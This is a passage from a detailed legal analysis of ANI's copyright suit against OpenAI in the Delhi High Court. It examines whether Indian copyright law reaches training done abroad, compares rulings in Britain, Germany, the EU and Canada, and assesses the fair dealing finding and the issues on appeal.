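Suppose a newspaper in London licensed the hospital report from ANI and published it on a British server, and OpenAI's crawler copied it from there to the United States. ANI would still own the copyright, because licensing an article does not transfer ownership. But no part of the copying would have happened in India. The Act could cover the copying only if Indian law applied to the report wherever ANI's customers published it.

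According to the Delhi High Court judgment, ANI argued that memorisation was likely because its works appear on many sites, including those of its subscribers. OpenAI accepts that a model may repeat text that occurs many times in its training data. But if ANI relies on those other copies to prove memorisation, it becomes harder for ANI to say that OpenAI took a particular article from ANI's own website.

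#### From Common Crawl

An American non-profit runs Common Crawl. Suppose its crawler copied the hospital report from ANI's website and OpenAI later downloaded the archive from an American server. ANI would be right that the report was taken from its website, but Common Crawl would have taken it. OpenAI's own copying would have taken place entirely in the United States.

Because OpenAI is the only defendant in this suit, ANI would need to show that OpenAI is responsible for what the archive did. ANI could argue that the archive's work was the first stage of collecting training data. That argument would be easier to make if OpenAI had requested the crawl, and much harder if the archive had collected the page for anyone to use.

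OpenAI may have used all three routes for different articles, or more than one for the same article. It could also have reasons not to argue that it used the last two. Justice Bansal found that OpenAI used ANI's freely available website, which supported his conclusion that OpenAI had not stored an infringing copy. Evidence of another source might help OpenAI's argument on territory but reopen questions about how it got the text. That risk is limited, because Justice Bansal also held that the requirement of a non-infringing copy applies only to computer programs.

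### Which connection with India should be enough?

Commentators have drawn quite different rules from the July ruling. Srinivas and Vinu think it allows an Indian court to reach conduct that took place largely abroad if "some link in the chain touches Indian soil". AZB & Partners put more weight on ANI's location and ChatGPT's users. In their view, a copyright owner based in India can bring claims over both training and outputs, at least at this early stage, if the AI company's services and outputs reach people in India. Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v OpenAI Shaping AI Copyright Law in India* describes a test based on whether the alleged effects occur in India.

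These differences matter because the rules would give different answers for the same hospital report:

| Connection required | ANI's own website | Subscriber's site abroad | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made a copy in India | Only if its crawler saved the page there | No | No, if OpenAI downloaded the archive abroad |
| OpenAI took the text from India | Probably, if the server was in India; otherwise doubtful | No | Doubtful, because another organisation took it |
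| The owner is in India and ChatGPT serves users there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the broadest rule, ANI would not have to prove where OpenAI found each article. But the rule comes close to making whether the Act applies depend on the same facts as whether the court can hear the case. ANI's office and ChatGPT's Indian users are good reasons for a Delhi court to hear the case, but they don't make a copy on an American server a copy in India.

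A rule based on effects has a similar weakness, because section 51(a) defines infringement by what someone does with a work, not by where the owner suffers the loss. Even if effects were enough, ANI has little evidence of them so far. AZB & Partners report that the judge found no proof that OpenAI's activities had caused ANI to lose subscribers or had harmed its syndication business.

Most commentators who examine the reasoning are sceptical, including some who like the overall result. In SpicyIP's commentary, law student Vishno Sudheendra welcomes the judgment's approach to fair dealing but objects that the alleged copying and training took place on American servers. Guadamuz calls the chain of events the only dubious part of the ruling. He argues that training and outputs are separate acts, and that combining them does what the limit on extraterritorial law should prevent.

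Srinivas and Vinu also criticise the judge for conflating training with output, and for assuming that the infringement happened wherever OpenAI trained the model. The second criticism is puzzling, since that assumption would place the infringement in the United States and help OpenAI. The first is stronger, since output shown in Delhi does not change where OpenAI made an earlier copy.

The law firms' summaries are more favourable to the finding, but they mostly describe it. Mondaq, for example, repeats the judge's point about cloud computing. The most developed defence is still the one the amicus Adarsh Ramanujan gave before the ruling. His approach of considering training as a whole makes practical sense. Reuters reports that a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to challenge offshore training in their own courts. A developer would then have some freedom to choose which country's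 law governed its copying.

But other countries could use the same approach against Indian companies. The judgment mentions Sarvam AI, an Indian company that launched its own language models in February 2026. If Sarvam copied an American newspaper's website onto servers in Bengaluru, the newspaper could argue that the copying began in the United States and that American law applied. A large training set contains pages from many countries, so the copies on one server could be subject to dozens of copyright laws, each with different exceptions. That is a strong reason for courts to require clear words from Parliament before reading the Act this way.

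The Division Bench does not have to settle all of this now. AZB & Partners think that whether the Act governs every aspect of overseas training is still open for trial, and the missing facts about servers and crawlers are a good reason to wait. The judges could also assume the facts most favourable to ANI that the record allows, which are that OpenAI collected the articles directly from a server in India and first saved them in the United States. If the Act does not cover the American copies even on those facts, the other routes cannot help ANI, and its training claim would need proof that OpenAI also made a copy in India.

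## How have other countries treated training done elsewhere?

Near the start of his judgment, Justice Bansal observed that courts facing new questions often look to foreign rulings for help, though the statutes behind those rulings may be quite different. He later drew on American decisions on fair dealing. He relied on no foreign authority on the question of territory, even though courts in Britain, Germany and Canada had dealt with models that a company trains in one country and offers in another.

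None of the main rulings abroad holds that a country's copyright law covers training copies made entirely in another country. Copyright owners have had more success with claims about what later reached their own country, such as the model's answers or the developer's business.

### Britain: *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging that it had copied Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to prove that at least some of the training took place there. Stability said that none had, and asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused in December 2023 because the evidence about location was mixed.

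Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty abandoned its training claim, along with another about the model's outputs, after eventually accepting that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. The judge later insisted on recording this in her order, which, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, notes that Getty withdrew this part of its case at the very end of the proceedings and that the court did not rule on it.

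OpenAI can therefore cite Getty's withdrawal as a sign of what experienced copyright lawyers thought they could prove, but not as a precedent. The court never had to consider an argument like the one Adarsh Ramanujan made in Delhi, that a copy made abroad can come under a country's law because the process began there.

Professor Scaria told the Delhi court that Getty had withdrawn its training claim, but the Delhi judgment cites the wrong ruling for this. It cites a January 2025 decision about whether one claimant could sue on behalf of many other copyright owners. Getty was still pursuing the training claim then. The trial judgment came on 4 November 2025.

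Getty also made a claim that did not depend on where the model was trained. British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work if the importer or dealer knows or has reason to believe that it is infringing. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that making the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in the UK would have infringed its copyright, and that Stability had imported and distributed the model there.

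The judge agreed in part, recognising that an "article" can be intangible, so a model need not arrive on a disk to count as an import (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model which has never contained a copy of a photograph cannot be an infringing copy of it, even if someone copied the photograph during training.

She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, according to the IPKat intellectual property blog's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

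If Getty wins, a developer could train a model anywhere and still be liable in Britain for bringing it in. ANI could not simply rely on that result, because the British rule requires a court to imagine that the model was made in Britain. The Indian Act has no such rule. It defines an infringing copy as one "made or imported in contravention of the provisions of this Act", so a court would still have to decide what the Act covers. The products also differ, since people in Britain could download Stable Diffusion onto their own computers, whereas ChatGPT's users send questions to a model in a data centre that may be abroad.

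### Germany: *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A week after the London judgment, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit over the lyrics of nine German songs. The claimant was GEMA, a society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. The suit concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same two models as in ANI's case. OpenAI says it trained both in the United States.

ANI cited the Munich court's ruling in Delhi. The Delhi High Court records that ANI summarised it as a finding that OpenAI's models had memorised training data and reproduced it as a result, for which the Munich court granted an injunction. The Munich court found copies in both the models and ChatGPT's answers. It rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models do not store particular training texts, which OpenAI also argues in Delhi, and that users were responsible for the answers they prompted. The ruling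 was a first-instance decision and was open to appeal.

GEMA did not need to show that OpenAI had gathered or stored its training data in Germany. Its claim rested on the model's answers and on the copy inside the model. The answers are easier to connect with Germany because people read them there, whereas the copy is located wherever the model is stored. If OpenAI kept a model only on American servers, it could object to a foreign claim over that copy just as it now objects to ANI's claim over the training data.

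The Munich ruling therefore helps ANI's output claim more than its training claim, and ANI used it for the output claim. But ANI lacks the kind of evidence GEMA had. In GEMA's case, ChatGPT had returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas ANI's examples all involve articles it published after both models had finished training.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because each depended on what the particular models contained. The London judge found that an image model contained no copies of Getty's photographs, while the Munich court found that two language models did contain GEMA's lyrics. Neither finding supports a general rule about whether models contain copies of the works used to train them.

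### The EU: *Like Company v. Google*

Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google Ireland in a court near Budapest. It alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them several times between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

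Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, recommended that the judges reject the training questions as hypothetical, since nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He added that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use that the EU's special right for press publishers covers.

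Szpunar discussed training anyway, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union. That discussion will carry limited weight because he warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional, and the judges do not need them to decide the case.

The Advocate General considered territory separately for the chatbot's answers and concluded that the press publishers' right can apply to them without breaching the principle of territoriality. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his test for when live retrieval engages the publisher's reproduction right. The result depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably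 that the reader no longer needs the original. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

Szpunar considered the territorial question separately for training and for answers, so a link between Europe and the answers did not automatically establish one between Europe and the training. Justice Bansal, by contrast, declined to separate ANI's two claims. Szpunar's method is closer to what OpenAI wants from the Division Bench.

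### Canada: the news publishers' suit in Ontario

In November 2024 a group of Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario. They alleged that it had copied their articles to train its models and broken their websites' terms of use. OpenAI asked the court not to hear the case, arguing that any crawling and training had taken place outside Ontario and that American courts were better placed to decide the dispute.

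The Ontario Superior Court of Justice let *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc.* proceed in a first-instance ruling in 2025. A Canadian court can hear a claim against a foreign defendant if the dispute has a real and substantial connection with the court's province. Doing business there is one recognised connection, and the judge found a good arguable case that OpenAI did business in Ontario.

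The Ontario ruling resembles Justice Bansal's finding on forum, which relied partly on OpenAI's offer of its services to people in Delhi. In Ontario the publishers used their own websites' terms of use against OpenAI, while in Delhi OpenAI used ChatGPT's terms against ANI. The publishers still have to establish that Canada's Copyright Act covers training in the United States, because the Ontario ruling did not decide this.

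An older Canadian case could help them, and is perhaps also the best foreign authority for ANI. In *Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a transmission between Canada and another country can be "both here and there". Canada's Copyright Act can apply if the transmission has a real and substantial connection with Canada, and the locations of the content provider, the host server and the user are all relevant. By that reasoning, sending an ANI article from a server in India to one in the United States could be an act in both countries.

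But the Canadian judges were considering the right to communicate music to the public. It makes sense to place a transmission in two countries because it needs a sender and a receiver, whereas a stored copy is in one place. ANI would have to persuade the Division Bench to extend the reasoning from sending a work to copying it on receipt.

### The EU AI Act and recital 106

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the supply of a model instead of the copying done to train it. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's operative provisions, applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" involved in the training took place.

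The recital's aim is close to Justice Bansal's. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that the recital is meant to prevent developers from choosing to train where the rules are weakest, and to give all developers in the EU market a level playing field.

In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argues that the AI Act creates uncertainty by trying to reach training outside the EU. An activity such as training mainly falls under the copyright law of the place where it happens, while the AI Act regulates any model available to users in the EU. If EU copyright law does not cover copying in California, a policy of complying with EU copyright law would seem to require nothing of that copying. A recital in the Act implies otherwise, but a recital can only help to interpret an EU law and cannot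 create a duty by itself.

The recital concerns a duty that regulators enforce as a condition of selling in the EU. Even on its broadest reading, it does not make a copy on an American server an infringement of European copyright, so it would not give a publisher what ANI is asking for. India's Copyright Act contains no similar provision. The European example therefore supports the policy behind Justice Bansal's reasoning, but suggests that a legislature should implement it.

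### Which connections did the Delhi court use?

These disputes connect a foreign-trained model to a country in several ways, and some of the connections have worked better than others:

| Connection with the country | Use elsewhere | Use in Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| The developer made training copies there | Getty relied on this, then withdrew for lack of evidence | Justice Bansal identified no such copy |
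| The developer took the work from there | The London and Munich rulings did not rest on this | He made it the start of his chain of events |
| The model is there, or the developer supplies it there | Getty's import claim failed and is under appeal; GEMA won over copies in the model; the AI Act regulates supply | He did not rely on this |
| Users receive the answers there | GEMA won; Szpunar accepts that answers can infringe in some circumstances | He used it for forum and to tie the training to the answers |
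| The developer does business there | The Ontario court used it for forum | He used it for forum |

The Ontario court reached the same conclusion on forum as Justice Bansal, allowing local publishers to sue a company that served local customers. ANI also has the advantage of section 62(2), which the Ontario publishers did not have.

His treatment of the training claim is more unusual. He relied most on access to the articles from India, a connection that did not decide either European judgment. He reinforced it with ChatGPT's answers in Delhi, a type of connection that is well supported abroad. But GEMA used answers to prove that the answers themselves infringed, not to extend its claim to earlier copying in another country.

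He could still be right, because the foreign courts were applying different statutes, and Getty withdrew its training claim, so the London court never ruled on it. But the Division Bench would go further than any of these rulings if it held that the articles' origin brings OpenAI's copies in the United States under the Indian Act.

### Is OpenAI's position the same everywhere?

OpenAI has argued in both Delhi and Ontario that courts there cannot hear local publishers' complaints about training because the training happened elsewhere.

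In Ontario, OpenAI argued that the court should not hear the case, and it initially argued the same in Delhi. Reuters reports that OpenAI's November filing there focuses instead on the reach of the Act. The Ontario court's rejection of the forum argument therefore does not contradict that filing.

In Munich, the place of training gave OpenAI less protection, so it mainly argued that its models did not store the lyrics and that users were responsible for the answers. This is consistent with its defence to ANI's output claim.

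OpenAI has been more accommodating towards European regulators. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on copyright and web crawling and is a voluntary way of meeting duties under the AI Act. ANI could cite this as evidence that OpenAI can follow another region's copyright rules while training in the United States. That would be a fair reply if OpenAI argued that complying with Indian law was impractical, but OpenAI can sign a voluntary code without conceding that foreign copyright law governs the training.

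## How secure is OpenAI's fair dealing win?

OpenAI has not yet needed its territorial argument in India, because Justice Bansal found for it on fair dealing. His refusal of an injunction looks fairly secure, since it also rests on practical grounds that appeal judges are reluctant to overturn. His fair dealing reasoning is less secure, because it depends on a generous reading of six words in the Copyright Act and on facts that nobody has yet tested in evidence.

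### Why OpenAI needed a defence

The 1957 Act gave authors the right to reproduce their work "in any material form", and Parliament added electronic storage in 1994. OpenAI asked the court not to read that addition literally, arguing that it makes copies only as a step towards extracting grammar and language patterns and that no human reads them. Professor Scaria broadly agreed, saying owners have no separate right over storage. Adarsh Ramanujan, the other amicus, thought even one act of storage was enough to infringe.

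Justice Bansal agreed with Ramanujan that section 14 does not distinguish temporary from permanent storage, and that a copier's purpose makes no difference under section 51. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily, so it needed an exception.

### Does training have a permitted purpose?

Section 52(1)(a) protects "a fair dealing with any work" for private or personal use, including research; for criticism or review; or for reporting current events. A defendant must first show that its use has one of these purposes and then that the use is fair. American fair use is more open, since American courts can excuse any kind of use after weighing several factors.

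OpenAI relied on the first purpose, which Parliament has reworded twice. In 1957 it read "research or private study". In 1994 Parliament changed it to "private use, including research", because the government feared that an "unduly narrow interpretation" of private study would lead to harassment of the public. Parliament added the words "or personal" in 2012. Justice Bansal took this history as a sign that Parliament kept widening the exception, and he read the exception liberally.

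He found support in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada ruling on a law library that photocopied material for lawyers. The court called fair dealing a user's right and held that lawyers' research still counts as research when they do it for profit. In *From CCH to ChatGPT*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist welcomes the Delhi ruling and credits *CCH* as its foundation. SpicyIP expects the user-rights reading to give Indian fair dealing "way more teeth" if other courts adopt it.

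#### Commercial use

ANI argued that a company training a product for profit cannot claim private use. Justice Bansal replied that Parliament expressly excluded commercial use in several other parts of section 52, such as those on amateur performances and library copies, but not in section 52(1)(a). Paid reviewers and journalists can also rely on the other two purposes in that clause.

ANI cited two cases that businesses had lost. A publisher of old examination papers could not rely on its student readers' private study, and the streaming service Wynk could not rely on its listeners' personal use. Justice Bansal distinguished both cases because those businesses supplied the copyrighted works to customers, whereas OpenAI uses ANI's articles internally. This is the most persuasive part of his reasoning about the purpose of OpenAI's use, though it assumes that ChatGPT does not pass the articles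 on to its users.

#### Private use

Justice Bansal relied on dictionary definitions to hold that a company's closed use can be "private". He said that only the models can access the training data, and that no member of the public can read or download it. Ramanujan had accepted that the training process is private but argued that the use is not, because the resulting product serves the public.

Justice Bansal also reasoned that if "private" and "personal" both referred to individuals, "private" would add nothing. But his own reading, in which "private" covers both companies and individuals, makes "personal" redundant instead, so this argument gives OpenAI little support.

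His main Indian authority on this point is also weaker than he suggests. He wrote that the Supreme Court, in *Academy of General Education v. B. Malini Mallya*, had treated a dance performance at an educational institution as private use. In the passage he quoted, the court said the institution could perform the dance if the performance fell within the exception, but did not decide whether it did. Ramanujan had warned against relying on these remarks, which he said the court made without hearing argument on the point.

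#### Research

Justice Bansal described research as careful investigation, usually done in private before publication. He said training fits that description because it analyses stored works to produce new knowledge and improve AI.

Justice Bansal extended the word to machines using the doctrine of updating construction, under which courts apply old statutes to later technology. The Supreme Court had used it in 1996 to admit a typewriter expert's opinion under an evidence statute from 1872. He added that if a robot replaced a human teacher, it would be regressive to deny the robot the Act's exception for teaching.

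Srinivas and Vinu, in LiveLaw, object that India has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. In their view, the judge in effect created one through interpretation, although Parliament has not amended the law to add it. They also doubt that the fair dealing exception, which Parliament wrote with human readers in mind, covers machine processing on an industrial scale.

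*CCH* is only a partial answer to this criticism because the two statutes differ. Canada's Act lists research as a separate purpose, and the Canadian judges said it was not limited to "non-commercial or private contexts". India's Act places research inside "private or personal use", but Justice Bansal treated the provisions as equivalent. If the Division Bench decides that OpenAI's use is not private, that use may not qualify as fair dealing even if it is called research.

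#### The 2012 explanation on storage

In 2012 Parliament also added an explanation to section 52(1)(a) that protects electronic storage of "any work" for the listed purposes. It also covers incidental storage of a computer program that "is not itself an infringing copy". ANI argued that this condition applies to every stored work, so OpenAI could not rely on copies it had made without permission.

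Justice Bansal held that the condition applies only to computer programs. He pointed to the commas that set off the words about programs, and to other exceptions that require a lawful copy only for programs. He added that ANI's reading would let a researcher photocopy a library page but not scan it.

His reading is the more natural one. ANI's would leave little of the exception if making an unlicensed copy were enough to disqualify a use. But on his reading, the explanation does not stop a developer from training on pirated works, so any such limit would have to come from the fairness test. He did not need to adopt so broad a reading here, because he also found that OpenAI had used freely available pages.

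### Is the use fair?

The Act does not define fairness, and Justice Bansal found that Indian courts had used several different tests. He set three questions of his own, which he linked to the Berne Convention's rule that exceptions must not unreasonably harm authors:

- **Does OpenAI use the articles only for training?** He concluded that it does, relying partly on OpenAI's documents and partly on the lack of any example of another use.
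- **Does the use compete with ANI or damage its legitimate interests?** He found that ChatGPT has many functions while ANI's business is news, and that ANI had offered no evidence of lost market share or subscription revenue.
- **Do ChatGPT's functions serve the public interest?** He found that they do, citing education, translation, research and tools for people with disabilities.

None of these questions concerns how much of each work OpenAI took. According to the Delhi High Court judgment, at least two earlier Indian decisions, including the court's own in *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News*, had treated the amount and importance of the copied material as relevant. The Indian Music Industry had argued that copying entire works could not be fair. OpenAI can reply that a different purpose may justify copying a whole work, as another Delhi judge suggested in a case about study guides.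 Justice Bansal quoted that passage but did not explain why the amount copied should not count here.

His third question is also very broad. Almost any useful product would pass it, because it concerns ChatGPT's value, not whether OpenAI needed ANI's articles to provide it.

#### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Justice Bansal supported his findings with two Californian decisions from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "quintessentially transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. He compared authors' fears of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta.

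The two judges disagreed about market harm. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person can use a language model to produce countless competing works. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful for that reason. He said Meta had won because the plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence. Justice Bansal quoted the schoolchildren passage from *Bartz* and the passage about purpose from *Kadrey*, but did not mention the disagreement.

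*Kadrey* therefore supports OpenAI less than it appears to. ANI also lost partly because it lacked evidence of harm, and it could supply that evidence later.

Indian precedent is also an obstacle to using these cases. In 2016, in a case about university photocopying, a Division Bench of the Delhi High Court held that American decisions applying the four-factor fair use test have no persuasive value in India. Justice Bansal recorded that holding and then relied on American decisions that applied the test. OpenAI's best answer is that an earlier Division Bench had already adopted the concept of transformative use in the study-guide litigation, so it no longer depends on American law.

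### Why did the output claim fail?

ANI lost the output claim because its examples did not show that ChatGPT had memorised its articles or copied a substantial part of them. The court did not decide this claim on fair dealing.

The biggest problem was that both models had finished training before ANI published the articles, so ChatGPT had probably found them on the web. The Munich court had stronger evidence in *GEMA v. OpenAI* because the claimant had excluded ChatGPT's online search function.

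The judge also compared the wording. At the hearings, ANI's counsel discussed only one of the nine examples, the interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother. ChatGPT first paraphrased her remarks, then gave a quotation when ANI asked it to say "exactly" what she had said. Justice Bansal called that request an adversarial prompt, one designed to extract a particular response. He added that the mother probably owned the copyright in her own words and the right to translate them.

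Some of this reasoning is open to challenge. ANI might own copyright in its English wording even if Chopra's mother controlled the right to translate her Hindi remarks, and the judge did not consider that wording separately. He also insisted on comparing whole articles with whole answers, although section 14 protects "any substantial part" of a work. The Bombay decision he cited for this approach expressly left open whether copying one striking scene could be substantial.

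These objections might restore an individual example's value as evidence, but they would not prove memorisation. The evidence of memorisation was mostly indirect. Justice Bansal quoted the finding in *Kadrey* that Meta's expert could not get its Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. He also quoted Scaria's reference to studies that found memorisation in about 0.03% of sampled images. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4 or GPT-4o repeats a widely syndicated news report. Justice Bansal left memorisation to be decided at trial.

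His position on RAG is less clear. Although ANI had not pleaded the point, he found provisionally in his conclusion that ChatGPT's RAG answers do not infringe because they are not substantially similar to the articles. That finding covers the examples before him, but it should not prevent ANI from pleading a proper claim about other answers.

### What does ANI argue on appeal?

ANI's main ground is that section 52 contains a closed list of purposes. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that Indian fair dealing is narrower than fair use and does not permit commercial exploitation at scale. The ground is strong on the meaning of "private" but weaker on commercial use, because Parliament did not expressly exclude commercial use from this exception.

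Jha reports in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* that ANI also says public availability gives OpenAI no right to copy and store its news. That is correct, but Justice Bansal did not hold otherwise. He accepted that free articles keep their copyright, and used their availability to show that OpenAI had not taken them from an unlawful source.

A third ground is the market for news licences. According to Srivastava, ANI argues that OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for news, and that a fairness test should take account of this market. ANI asks why OpenAI would need those licences if training is fair dealing. OpenAI could answer that a licence may buy other things, including access to paywalled archives, permission to display articles and protection from lawsuits. Even so, lost licence fees are a possible harm, and Justice Bansal did not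 weigh them in his fairness test.

The judge found that ANI had not shown a loss of subscribers, revenue or market share. Srinivas and Vinu go further and say he found that ANI could not show a real licensing market for its content, but the judgment contains no such finding. He separately found that needing licences from many sources would make developing a language model economically unviable. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts that view with a government white paper's proposal for a mandatory blanket licence, which would avoid negotiations with each publisher.

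Finally, ANI argues that Justice Bansal's finding that an injunction would harm AI development and the public is inconsistent with OpenAI's pleading that ANI's content was a minuscule fraction of its training data. ANI has a point if the order would only stop OpenAI from collecting more of ANI's articles. But ANI also wanted OpenAI to delete ANI's works in whatever form OpenAI held them, which could be far more disruptive if it applied to trained models. The judge also considered the effect on other developers.

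### How far can the Division Bench interfere?

The usual standard comes from *Wander Ltd v. Antox India*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision in a brand name dispute. A single judge had refused an interim injunction, a Division Bench granted one, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. It held that appeal judges should not replace the first judge's discretion with their own unless that judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored settled principles on interim injunctions. They should uphold a conclusion that was reasonably possible on the material, even if they would have decided differently.

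This standard strongly protects Justice Bansal's practical reasons for refusing an injunction. ANI could block OpenAI's crawlers, and OpenAI said it had already blocked ANI's site for both training and search. ANI had also offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money could compensate it. ANI replied that OpenAI could still copy its articles from subscribers' websites. The judge answered that the subscribers could block OpenAI too, which helps ANI little because it does not run those sites. Still, his overall conclusion was reasonably open to him.

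The meaning of section 52, however, is a question of law, and *Wander* does not require the Division Bench to preserve a legal error. OpenAI can argue that Justice Bansal did not ignore settled law, since no Indian court had ruled on AI training before and there was no single test of fairness. ANI can reply that he read the word "private" too broadly and left out a factor that earlier courts had considered.

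The Division Bench could therefore reject his reading of section 52 and still refuse an injunction. That would leave OpenAI free to operate as before but take away its main defence to the training claim. The judges could also decide ANI's appeal on the balance of convenience alone and leave fair dealing for trial. An injunction seems the least likely result, because ANI would have to overcome both the fair dealing finding and the practical reasons for refusing one.

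### Which facts could change at trial?

Even if the ruling is upheld on appeal, paragraph 274 of the judgment leaves the final outcome of the suit open. That formally protects ANI, but the ruling may still have wide influence. Bar and Bench's *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?* warns that interim copyright rulings tend to become settled law. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, expect Indian courts to build on this one in their approach to AI training.

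At trial, ANI can challenge both the facts and the law behind the ruling, but it first needs to identify at least one article from its website that OpenAI used for training. Justice Bansal said that ANI had not identified any, and that its plaint therefore had "no factual foundation" for a finding of infringement on the training claim. He considered the claim only because OpenAI admitted temporary storage. OpenAI told the court that American law requires it to preserve its training data, so records that could identify the articles may still exist.

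| Fact supporting OpenAI in July | Basis for it | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It used freely available pages | ANI did not allege that OpenAI used unauthorised sources or broke through a paywall | Crawler logs or dataset records that show another source |
| It keeps the training data closed and uses it only for training | OpenAI's documents, and no contrary example from ANI | Records of the data being shared or put to another use |
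| Its models do not repeat ANI's articles | ANI's examples were too recent to test memorisation | Tests with older articles, ordinary prompts and web search switched off |
| ANI has suffered no economic harm | ANI filed no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue | ANI's accounts, web traffic, customer testimony or failed licence negotiations |

Evidence of economic harm should be the easiest for ANI to produce because much of it would come from its own business. But ANI would have to connect any loss to OpenAI, and preferably to training, since live search may be able to give readers a news summary even if the model was never trained on ANI's articles.

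Proof of memorisation would damage OpenAI's case more. If its models can reproduce substantial parts of older ANI articles for users, OpenAI could hardly call its use of those articles private or limited to training. ANI would also have the evidence its output claim lacked in July. A few isolated passages might not be enough, particularly if ANI needed elaborate prompts to get them, but repeated copying in response to ordinary questions would undermine OpenAI's case on both the purpose and fairness tests.

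## Why would the winning side contest this finding and no other?

OpenAI's November filing asks the Division Bench to overturn the finding that Indian copyright law applied to its training because it accessed ANI's content from India. This description comes from Reuters, which quotes one sentence of the filing and summarises the rest. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked for comment, so its reasons can only be inferred from the July ruling, the rules on appeals and what OpenAI would gain from each possible result.

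The filing apparently does not challenge the fair dealing finding. 凤凰网's *OpenAI反问印度法院* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Reuters story, states this outright. OpenAI won mainly because of that finding, so it had little reason to challenge it. The omission therefore does not show how confident OpenAI is about fair dealing.

### What else could OpenAI have contested?

Justice Bansal decided several other points against OpenAI. He held that the Delhi High Court may hear the suit, that ANI owns the copyright in its original articles for the purposes of the application, and that even temporary electronic storage engages ANI's right of reproduction. Reuters mentions no challenge to any of these.

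The ownership finding does OpenAI little harm, since it can still dispute individual articles at trial. The storage finding matters more. If the Division Bench held that temporary storage for training is not reproduction at all, the training claim would largely fail wherever the servers were, and OpenAI could train models in India on the same basis. But that argument is hard to win because section 14 expressly covers electronic storage. If OpenAI was choosing between the storage and territorial arguments, it picked the stronger one, because the territorial argument starts from a point Justice Bansal accepted, that the Act has no force outside India.

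Storyboard18's *ChatGPT data stored outside India, copyright act does not apply* (2025) reported that OpenAI made this argument to Justice Bansal in April 2025, more than a year before he ruled. OpenAI may also simply believe it was right then and want a higher bench to agree.

### Does the filing attack forum jurisdiction too?

Reuters does not report whether OpenAI has also asked the Division Bench to hold that Delhi is the wrong court. The sentence it quotes, about where the acts behind the training claim took place, would fit either argument.

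If OpenAI won on the reach of the Act, the Delhi High Court would keep the suit, but ANI would lose the training claim because Indian law gave it no right to complain. ANI could not bring that claim again under the same Act in another Indian court. If OpenAI won on forum instead, the court would decline to decide the training claim, and ANI could take it to a court with jurisdiction, most likely in the United States.

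Winning on forum would undermine the fair dealing finding that protects OpenAI, because a court with no power to hear the training claim has no power to find that the training is fair dealing. Arguing about the reach of the Act avoids this problem, because OpenAI would be asking the same court to reject the same claim for a different reason. Forum is also OpenAI's weaker argument, given ANI's Delhi office. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to limit its challenge to the reach of the Act. Reuters' account suggests that it did, but only the filing or an order of the Division Bench can show for certain whether it did.

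### Why a winner cannot simply appeal

Indian procedure distinguishes a court's order from the findings it makes in reaching it. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* quotes the July order from the end of the judgment: "Accordingly, I.A. 45300/2024 is dismissed." OpenAI does not object to this dismissal of ANI's application for an injunction, but it does object to the finding in paragraph 55.

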